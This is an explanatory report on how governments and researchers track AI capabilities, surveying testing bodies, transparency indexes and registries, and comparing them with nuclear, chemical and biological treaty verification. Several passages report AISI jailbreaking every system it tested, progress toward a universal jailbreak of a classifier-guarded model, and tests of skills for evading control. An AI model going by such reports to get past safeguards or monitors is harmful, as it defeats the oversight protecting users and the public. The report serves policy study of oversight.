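# Keeping Track of What AI Systems Can Do: Registries, Testing and Overviews of the AI Landscape

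## What an overview of AI capabilities would be, and what it is for

An overview of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities is a regularly updated account of which AI systems exist, what they can do and who can use them. Governments keep similar accounts of prices and road traffic and use them to make policy. Information about AI is scattered across many bodies that test some systems or list others, and people who work on the subject disagree about whether this information, taken together, is enough to act on.

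Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. A model is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. People almost never use a model on its own. They use an AI system, which combines a model with instructions, tools, safeguards and other software. Chatbots are AI systems, and so are agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent might read a bug report, change the code, run the tests and try again when they fail.

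Developers also differ in how they release their models. Some publish the weights, so anyone can download, change and run the model. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model once copies have spread. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them monitor how customers use the model, add safeguards, or withdraw it. Nearly all developers also use their models internally, often before releasing them and sometimes without ever doing so. This internal deployment matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the developer's own staff usually get to use them first.

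Capability, finally, means what a system can do when someone competent tries to get it to do it, which may differ from what it usually does or what a tester happens to see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how much testers can miss. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, reports that testers need large budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, to understand what recent models can do in hacking. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when the budget reached ten million tokens or more, and a few tasks needed fifty million. A tester who stopped at one million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model. On public software-engineering tests, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved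 performance by about a quarter.

Test results depend partly on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability. A pass shows that the system can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it in that attempt, with that budget and those tools.

### Why a list of models is not an overview

A complete list of models, with a careful test score for each, would still leave out most of what a reader wants to know, because the same model's ability varies with the tools around it, the safeguards on it and the person using it.

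Tools come first because the measurements are best there. The harness, or scaffold, is the software between a model and its task. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can call, and when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the harness changed and the model stayed the same. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under the standardized harness, so changing the harness moved Opus 4.5's score about twice as far as the whole spread between the six models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, and among models of comparable strength, the harness often determines performance more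 than the model does.

That may be too strong as a general rule. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one, so some of the reported gaps reflect how well the harness was connected. The paper's own experiments found harness effects only in particular pairings of model and harness, and the direction of the effect changed from model to model. An effect that depends on the pairing makes an overview harder to keep than a large, steady effect would, because somebody has to test the pairings instead of testing each model once and adding a fixed number of points for a good harness.

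A model's safeguards and who is using it can affect what it can do even more than its tools. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had the safeguards on hacking lifted, was for a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 ran behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from answering. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while the company described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. A list with a single entry for this model would have to record its hacking ability as either nil or the best of any model, and each would be accurate for only some users.

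The zero result came from tests in which nobody tried to get round the safeguards. When AISI tried, it made progress within a brief first testing period towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. So what Fable 5 could do for a determined attacker was somewhere above zero and depended on how hard the attacker worked.

The number of versions has since grown. Anthropic planned to give some biologists access to a version with the biology safeguards removed but the hacking safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) then set out three tiers of access for security professionals the company has vetted, while its generally available models still blocked most security work. If 50 models each ran under 6 harnesses for 3 classes of user, a list of the models would have 50 lines, and an overview could have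 up to 900.

People usually want to know about aggregate capability, meaning what all available AI systems together make possible, given who can use them, at what cost and at what scale. Even 900 good entries would not quite answer that question. Agents make aggregate capability hard to assess because what they can do depends on tools that other people build. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 such tools and still describes its results as a lower bound, since developers also write private tools and distribute others through channels the study did not cover.

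### The 2021 proposal

The idea that governments should keep track of all this is older than most of the systems in question. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made the case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, when Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. They saw governments repeatedly caught off guard by the facial recognition that Clearview AI and others had spread, faked video, and recommendation systems that seemed to radicalize people. They argued that officials lacked detailed and timely information about AI, and that the expert meetings they usually called were too slow and infrequent to supply it.

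Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is measuring it repeatedly to show changes. Much of their proposal depends on this distinction, which they illustrate mainly with facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred such systems and found marked demographic differences. Both were audits at a single moment. Because developers keep updating their products, a result from one year may not describe the product on sale in the next, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of results.

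They wanted governments to watch the abilities and effects of AI systems already in use, including bias, robustness and "dual use" abilities that can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. They also wanted governments to watch progress in research, which a government could follow through publication counts, scores on standard tests, and the inputs to AI (computing power, data, talent and money). They thought rising inputs might sometimes give an earlier warning than rising scores. They also suggested looking closely at fields that matter for security, such as AI systems that attack or defend other software on their own. A jump in research on attack might then prompt a government to spend more on defence.

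Whittlestone and Clark did not ask for a large new agency at once. They feared a "measurement body" that produced figures nobody in government had asked for, and so proposed small pilot projects, each tied to a policy problem with a known official behind it. Some would produce knowledge about AI itself:

- a survey of training datasets to see whom they do and do not represent, with money to fill the gaps
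- competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, or to test industrial robots
- a national record of concrete harms that AI systems have caused
- a measure of how much of the talent, data and computing power each developer controls

The remaining pilots were closer to economic policy: comparing countries' research, paying for better tests in commercially important fields, following the use of AI in particular jobs, and tracking its adoption by sector. The authors predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of oversight, officials would pass hurried, ill-informed laws after each surprise, and private money would fund measurement that suited commercial interests.

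One assumption in the proposal no longer holds up. The proposal argued that outsiders can understand AI because researchers publish openly and companies sell what they make, and a footnote added that governments should seek no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer would get. In 2021 that was a reasonable way to keep the plan modest. An official who followed this advice in June 2026 would have bought access to Fable 5, seen it make no progress on the hacking tests, and learned about Mythos 5 only from what its developer chose to publish.

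### What researchers now call ecosystem monitoring

Researchers have since named this work "ecosystem monitoring". *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes it as collecting information about the stakeholders, trends and impacts of AI, and credits Reuel and colleagues (2024) with identifying it as an underdeveloped capacity. The term also appears in the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of priorities for technical safety research that more than a hundred people from universities, companies, governments and civil society helped to draft. The 2025 text classed ecosystem monitoring as a form of control, alongside methods for watching a single running system. A revision made after a second meeting in May 2026 moved it to a new part on societal resilience. The contributors moved it because misuse and malfunctions had kept growing, which they thought made it clear that prevention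 alone was not enough.

In the revised text, ecosystem monitoring covers methods that support "the identification and tracking of AI systems, data, and impacts". Some involve learning from cloud providers who is using computing power and for what. Others trace where a model or a piece of AI-generated content came from, or look for dangerous patterns among a service's users. The contributors also want outside authorities to know more about internal deployment, because developers now use their strongest models in-house first, including to build new models and oversee safety work.

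They acknowledge that thorough awareness of AI use, and of agents acting online, is inherently hard to maintain. An adversary can get around most of the methods, and many proposed methods are not yet in use. They add that forensic fingerprinting can also be evaded but is still useful.

The admission concerns use and agents, which number in the millions and can appear anywhere. It does not explicitly extend to the strongest models, which come from far fewer developers and need a great deal of hardware to train. An overview might therefore be fairly complete about those models but include little about what people build on them. The revised text also covers capability testing mostly in a different part, on risk assessment, so even this agenda keeps the question of what systems can do somewhat separate from the question of where they are.

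### Five questions to ask of any overview

Whittlestone and Clark fear a body that measures things nobody needs, so one way to judge an overview is by the decisions it could inform. Five questions cover most of these decisions.

1. Which systems exist? The answer settles whom a rule applies to and whom an inspector should visit. It also helps after an incident, when investigators have to work out which model was involved and who is responsible for it.

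2. What can each do? Lawmakers need this to set a legal threshold, the line above which a developer must report a model, test it further or add safeguards. An answer that leaves out the harness and the token budget is of little use here, because weak elicitation can make a model look as if it falls below the line.

3. Who can use them, and at what cost? This is the question for warning defenders. While only vetted organizations have a strong hacking model, the people who maintain software have time to find and repair flaws. The time runs out when anyone can download an equivalent, and the contributors to the revised Singapore text cite estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Price belongs in the answer too. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a ten-million-token attempt at a task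 would have cost between $100 and $500, which is within reach of a small criminal group as well as a state.

4. What exists but is not public? Governments need to know this to judge how long they have to prepare before an ability becomes widely available, and whether to compel developers to tell them more. It bears on international agreements as well, since a country has little reason to accept limits that a rival could evade behind a laboratory's doors.

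5. How quickly does the answer go out of date? This determines how often to test again, how many staff the work needs, and when a threshold is due for revision. Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with version 5.1 by early October 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9, at a price one fifth below that of June. In between, the company had also suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it, which would have changed the answer to the third question twice while the weights stayed the same. An overview with an annual edition would have missed all of it.

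## Who tracks AI capabilities now, and what they miss

At least ten organizations and publications track some part of the aggregate capabilities of deployed AI, so people who claim that nobody tracks these capabilities are wrong if they mean that nobody is looking. It is harder to tell whether anyone tracks enough of them.

Four of the ten run tests. AISI runs them for the British government. Its US counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its results. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs standard tests on most of the well-known models that people can buy or download, and lists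 their prices and speeds beside the scores.

The other six mostly organize what others have found or disclosed. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, with estimates of the computing power used to train them. Stanford University's AI Index compiles statistics on AI each year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps databases of AI policies and incidents and rates AI in general against human abilities. The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI for governments. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, and the AI Agent Index documents prominent agents, largely from public information.

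| Tracker | Which systems exist? | What can each do? | Who can use them, and at what cost? | What exists but is not public? | How current is it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No list; tests selected frontier systems | Yes, mainly in security fields | Partly: strength of safeguards, lag of open-weight models | Tests some models before release | Several posts a month; one *Trends Report* | Most deployed systems; prices |
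| CAISI (now CAISSI) | No list; tests selected models | Yes, for the models it tests | Little | Has tested some models before release | Not publishing | Anything the public can now read |
| METR | No | Yes, by length of task, mostly in software | No | Sometimes, through work with developers | New results as it tests new models | Abilities outside its tasks; prices |
| Artificial Analysis | Models on sale or free to download | Yes, on standard tests | Yes: price, speed, open weights | No | Continuous | Most misuse and safeguards; private agents |
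| Epoch AI | Notable models | Partly, from test scores | Partly: whether weights are open | No | Continuous | Obscure models; most agents |
| AI Index | Counts of notable models | Summaries of others' results | Statistics on prices and adoption | No | Yearly | Most individual systems; changes within a year |
| OECD | No | AI in general, not each system | Adoption by country | No | Incidents continuously; ability ratings occasionally | Individual systems |
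| International AI Safety Report | No | Review of published evidence | In general terms | No | About yearly, with updates between editions | Tests of its own |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 13 companies' main models | No: whether companies publish tests | Asks, but most companies disclose little | No | Editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Ability itself; small developers |
| AI Agent Index | Selected prominent agents | No: features and safety practices | Partly | No | Editions about a year apart | Private and lesser-known agents |

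Trackers answer the second question best and the fourth worst. Only the three that work directly with developers see anything before release, and then only what a developer agrees to show them. No tracker tries to list every deployed system or routinely tests different combinations of model, harness and class of user, though ability depends on them.

The ten trackers also share much of their evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, uses test results from Artificial Analysis and METR to work out how far open models lag behind closed ones, and it uses Epoch AI's estimates for the scale of proprietary models. An error in one tracker's data can therefore turn up in several others, and two trackers may agree only because they used the same data.

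### AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*

The *Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, is the closest thing to an official public overview of what frontier models can do. It pools two years of tests, beginning in November 2023, on more than 30 systems. The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, the skills an AI system would need to act alone or evade control, the strength of safeguards, and some effects on society. Some tests are question sets that software can mark. Others put an agent inside a simulated network to see how far it can break in, and still others compare people who work with AI against people who have only the internet.

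AISI found rapid progress in every field it tested. In late 2023 the best models succeeded at less than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and two years later they succeeded at half. In 2025 a model first completed some hacking tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, success rose from under 5% to over 40%. Experts with doctorates scored about 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and models passed that score in 2024 and then kept improving. AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tried, although the effort varied a lot. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

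Most of AISI's charts plot the best result so far at each date without naming the model behind it. AISI says it wants to show trends rather than compare developers. Anonymity probably also makes developers more willing to cooperate, since they give AISI access voluntarily. But leaving out the names removes much of the information an overview needs. A reader learns that some model completed an expert-level hacking task in 2025, but not which model it was, whether it was on sale, what it cost or how many others came close.

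The results are also more likely to be too low than too high. AISI says it often could not train the models further, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build special software, called a scaffold, around them. In one of its experiments, two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points, and the improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old one had used. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, well short of the ten million or more that some hacking tasks need.

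AISI came closest to assessing aggregate capability in a study of finance tools for AI agents. It picked out more than a thousand of these tools from 27,899 public listings and graded each by how much freedom it gave an AI system. Newly published tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. This is useful evidence about what people are building, but AISI did not check whether the tools worked as their publishers described.

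AISI promised regular editions of its *Trends Report*, but its *Blog* listed no second edition as of late November 2026. By then, parts of the first were well out of date. It had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026, AISI said the doubling time was a few months and shrinking. The *Trends Report* also described frontier models as struggling with realistic multi-step attacks, but by early May two models had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

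During 2026 AISI instead published separate findings, which usually name the model. It reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon after. In July it joined CAISI in testing the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Also in July, AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. These posts are more useful than the *Trends Report* to anyone who has to warn defenders about a particular model. But readers have to put them together, and each covers whatever AISI chose to test that month.

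### Yearly reviews of other people's evidence

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the widest authorship of the ten. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes the 2026 edition as the work of independent experts with input from over 100 specialists across more than 30 countries and international organizations. That edition focuses on emerging risks from the most advanced systems and adds scenarios and forecasts that draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. It reports large advances since the first edition in mathematics, coding and working autonomously, and attributes them to new training methods more than to larger models. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

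A review like this is useful for showing where experts agree and how strong the evidence is. It necessarily lags behind the research it reviews, so its authors have begun to publish shorter updates between editions. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), for instance, covers technical safeguards and risk management. The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, which released a preliminary report in July 2026.

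Stanford's AI Index is broader still, with statistics on research, test performance, investment, adoption, policy and public opinion. It is useful for questions about long-term trends, such as whether a given level of performance is getting cheaper. Most of its figures come from other sources, including Epoch AI, and it comes out once a year.

### What the fall in the Transparency Index measures

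Developers could fill many of the gaps in the table if they disclosed more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much they disclose. Its researchers, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, check each company against 100 indicators and give a point for each one it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

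The index scores companies on how much they tell the public, regardless of what their models can do. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed, among other things, that its model had cost about $10 million to build.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Much of the fall has causes other than companies becoming more secretive.

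Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 test, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only 9 were unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however broad, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives the two averages with the same caution about changed criteria.

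The index also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the nine companies that appeared in both years average about 49, which removes roughly half of the drop from 58. According to Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, and Anthropic and Mistral wrote theirs in 2024 but not in 2025.

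Some companies did disclose less in 2025. AI21 Labs withheld the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions it had disclosed in 2024. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a drop that seems too large to be explained by new wording alone. Still, the low scores are better evidence of poor disclosure than the decline is, because they don't depend on comparing two different tests.

Companies disclose least about some of the subjects an overview most needs. On average, they earned 25% of the available points for usage data, 29% for the model's impact (which products use it and how many people use those products) and 40% for capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a score reflects material the model had already seen. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others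 earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size. Without usage figures, outsiders cannot infer from a model's capabilities what people are doing with it.

The index is also slow, taking the researchers a year to produce. The December 2025 edition scored each company on its main model as of May, which for OpenAI was o3. That edition was still the latest a year later.

### How many governments can track deployments

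Governments can compel disclosures that researchers can only request, but few seem to have used that power to find out which AI systems are running. The best comparison of countries is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The conference is an international organization based in China, and researchers from Renmin University, the University of Cambridge and a Beijing safety institute led the work. The report rates 24 countries on 22 measures of readiness, using public evidence up to the end of August 2026.

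The World Internet Conference assesses how ready countries are to register AI systems, audit them and detect anomalies. To count as having relatively stable arrangements, a country needs a register that the public can search and a record of actual audits or inspections since 2024. This is one of the five measures on which countries are least ready. On the other four, between about a fifth and just under 30% of countries have relatively stable arrangements. If the share is similar for this measure, around six of the 24 governments have them.

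Countries did much better on monitoring risks, where about two thirds have stable arrangements. The standard is lower, since a country can qualify with an official body responsible for monitoring, a report on AI risks, and regular publication or warnings. It can do all of this without having a list of the AI systems it warns about.

A government can get the highest rating for tracking without knowing what any registered system can do, so probably fewer than six keep a full overview. On the other hand, the researchers left out military AI and counted only what they could find in public, so a secret register would have earned a country no credit. They note that finding no evidence of an arrangement does not show that none exists.

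### The case that somebody already has the picture

There is a good case that a government hardly needs to know about thousands of weaker AI systems. The most important models are few, and several organizations test each of them. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Developers also run their own tests, and Artificial Analysis and METR test many of the same models. If frontier models are the most capable, testing them thoroughly gives a rough upper limit on what other models can do.

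The argument works for what the best available model can do, but less well for aggregate capability, which also depends on price and the number of users. In an invented example, model A succeeds at a hacking task 60% of the time, costs $500 per attempt and is available to 40 vetted organizations. Model B succeeds 40% of the time, costs $5 per attempt to run and is free for anyone to download. Testers would rank A first. But if each user spends $5,000, the 40 organizations succeed a total of 240 times with A, while a thousand users of B succeed 400,000 times.

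A second argument is that the overview already exists but the public cannot see it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that, before the *Trends Report*, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the *Trends Report*, adds that AISI tests systems before and after deployment and that its findings reach national security partners and other governments. AISI sometimes gets a model before the public does, or with different safeguards. Developers can see how customers use the models they host. An agency that combined these sources would know far more than any tracker in the table publishes, and it would have good reasons not to disclose it.

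Outsiders can't rule out that some body holds a private overview, but what AISI has published gives some reason for doubt. AISI would be a likely holder, yet for the *Trends Report* it relied on other people's tests to compare open and closed models and on public listings to study agents' tools. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI wrote that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now arise during development itself. This is only weak evidence, because it concerns oversight more than knowledge. A stronger reason is that some of the information may not exist anywhere. Each developer sees only its own customers. When people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, often nobody else records what they do with it, so an agency may have no records to collect.

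### Which parts of the claim hold

The claim is false for the abilities of individual frontier models after release, because several competent bodies measure them, though they sometimes underestimate them. It is true of aggregate capability, at least in public, because none of the ten trackers combines what systems can do with the tools around them, who can use them, at what price and in what numbers. It also seems true of most governments, judging by the 24-country comparison. For unreleased models the public evidence is inconclusive, and some agency may know a good deal about them. A complete private overview is still unlikely because of the copies of open-weight models.

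A small team could fill some of these gaps by collecting the test scores, prices and terms of access that are already public for many models and keeping them up to date, but nobody has done this. Usage figures and details of unreleased models are harder to get, because developers hold that information and most have chosen not to share it.

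## How nuclear, chemical and biological capabilities have been declared and checked

Governments have long wanted to know which countries could build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The technologies involved also have civilian uses, so looking for factories that make only weapons can't answer the question. Each kind of weapon has a treaty system in which states declare some of what they have or do. Inspectors check the nuclear and chemical declarations, but nobody checks the biological ones. The three systems have run for decades, and someone planning an overview of AI can probably learn more from their failures than from the treaty texts.

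### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts nuclear material and does not try to measure a country's expertise. Under *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the IAEA's standard text since 1972, a state accepts checks on all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities. These checks, called safeguards, are only meant to verify that the state does not divert the material to nuclear explosives.

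Plant operators divide each site into areas where they can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area they do the same sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The state reports the figures. Inspectors compare them with the plant's records, count and weigh items, and send samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

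The sum rarely comes to zero because no measurement is exact, so the IAEA needs a way to judge how much missing material matters. It uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

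In an invented example, a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 850 kg, so it should have 50 kg left. Inspectors find 47 kg. The missing 3 kg is less than half a significant quantity and may be only measurement error. But a 1% error in measuring the 850 kg shipped would be 8.5 kg, enough to hide the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. Accounting alone is therefore too imprecise at plants that handle a lot of material, and the cameras and seals matter more there.

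The significant quantity also gives the IAEA a common unit for adding up different materials. According to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), for example, the 130 states for which the IAEA had drawn up individual safeguards plans held 97% of the relevant material.

All this is possible because nuclear material is scarce, physical and radioactive, and because making it usable in a weapon takes large, specialized plants. There are few enough of these plants for inspectors to visit. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

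The accounts leave out the most capable countries, however. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they choose. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only at particular sites. The IAEA therefore knows very little about existing arsenals, though it knows a lot about countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

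### What Iraq's declarations left out

Iraq had signed a standard safeguards agreement, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors. The amounts they found matched Iraq's declarations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to look anywhere in the country. With help from a defector and intelligence from other governments, they found that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium for a bomb with large electromagnetic machines, and had declared none of this work. Some of it had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never entered.

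A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Iraq's declaration was largely correct, because the material it listed was there, but it was far from complete. Better accounting would not have helped, because checking the items on a list only tests whether the list is correct. To test completeness, inspectors have to look for undeclared items in undeclared places.

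The IAEA later explained that its system had focused mainly on what states declared, and that events in Iraq and then North Korea showed it also had to look for what they had not declared. In North Korea, inspectors found the problem themselves in 1992, when their samples implied that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had said. Iraq ran its undeclared programme on separate premises with separate material, so the programme caused no discrepancies in the accounts and was discovered only because of a war.

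In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can choose to add to its existing safeguards agreement. Besides their nuclear material, states that adopt it must also report uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, exports of specialized equipment, relevant research even where it uses no nuclear material, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium, which are hard to clean away completely. The IAEA compares the declarations and inspection results with satellite images and trade records, and asks the state to explain inconsistencies, such as imports of parts for a plant it has not declared.

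The protocol has helped, but slowly. By June 30, 2025, it was in force in 144 states. For 2024, 27 years after the protocol's approval, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states, about 40% of the 190 where it applied safeguards. In 61 others that also had the protocol, it could reach a conclusion only about the material they had declared.

Even good accounts go out of date when inspectors lose access. The IAEA's director general told its board that the agency could not ignore Iran's stockpile of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, or give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful while questions remained open. At the 60% enrichment the agency had reported, 400 kg amounts to nearly ten significant quantities. IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities after the June 2025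 military attacks on Iranian sites, but had not regained full access.

### Sorting chemicals by danger and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Each schedule has its own threshold for declaration, because the chemical industry is far too large for anyone to account for every kilogram. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, collects the declarations from 193 member states and inspects a sample of sites. The inspection figures in the table are for 2024 and come from OPCW (2025).

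| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Inspections | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with almost no other use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost any; research laboratories can make up to 100 g undeclared | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with modest industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | From 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 42 | 18 |
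| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 10 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 137 | 8 |

The OPCW's longest inspections are at sites with the most dangerous chemicals, but over two thirds of its visits are to ordinary chemical plants, which are far more numerous and some of which could switch to making ingredients for weapons. Member states declare roughly 5,000 industrial sites, so 200 inspections a year cover about 4% of them. Before the pandemic, the plan was for 241. Facilities for the most dangerous chemicals, listed in Schedule 1, are much rarer, and only 24 states have declared one (OPCW, 2025).

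States report what their industry did last year and what they expect it to do next year. For example, the UK government filed its report on 2024 in March 2025 and had filed its forecasts for 2026 by September. Inspectors can compare the forecasts with what later happened. Trade can also be checked, because the exporting and importing countries both report the same shipment and the OPCW can ask about any difference.

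The treaty also required states to declare and destroy existing weapons. Eight states declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the last declared stockpile had been destroyed by July 2023. One of the eight asked the OPCW to protect its identity, and the OPCW still refers to it as "a State Party" in its annual report. AISI's anonymous charts withhold identities in much the same way, although the OPCW's inspectors at least know whose weapons they counted.

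Syria's case shows that a state's declaration can be unreliable. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus, and submitted a declaration. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes numerous gaps and inconsistencies that its staff found over the next 11 years. They knew the declaration was wrong but could not establish what was missing. The OPCW could visit undeclared sites and question former officials only after President Assad fled in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reports that new information supports its earlier view that the Assad government had hidden the extent of the programme. Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) transcribes a March 2026 briefing in which a speaker said Syria may have been required to declare at least two of the locations the OPCW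 had visited.

In such cases, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any place in another member's territory. No state had requested one by the end of 2024. States may be reluctant because they might reveal how they learned of a violation, and would be embarrassed if the accusation turned out to be wrong.

Lists of chemicals go out of date too. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a Novichok, a family of agents that was not on any schedule. Member states added such agents the following year. Chlorine, which Syrian forces used as a weapon, is still unlisted because industry uses so much of it. These attacks were illegal anyway, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but routine declarations could not have warned anyone about either.

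### Biological reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons and has 190 member states, but it has no inspectors, for both technical and political reasons. Anyone with the right equipment can grow a large quantity of bacteria from one vial, so inspectors would learn little from knowing how much a laboratory has in its freezer. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiations on a binding verification protocol collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

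Since 1987, the treaty's members have instead exchanged yearly reports called confidence-building measures. The reports cover high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publication of research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. They list places and activities but do not account for material.

Participation was poor for decades. States sent 30 reports in 1987 and 71 in 2010, by the BioWeapons Prevention Project's count. The total changed little for much of that time, with 40 reports in 2000, 33 in 2003 and 46 in 2005 (European Union, 2006). Many of the forms were inconsistent or incomplete, according to the same study. The number of reports reached 92 in 2021, the first year in which half the members took part, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures*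 (2022). It reached 100 in 2023 (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2023).

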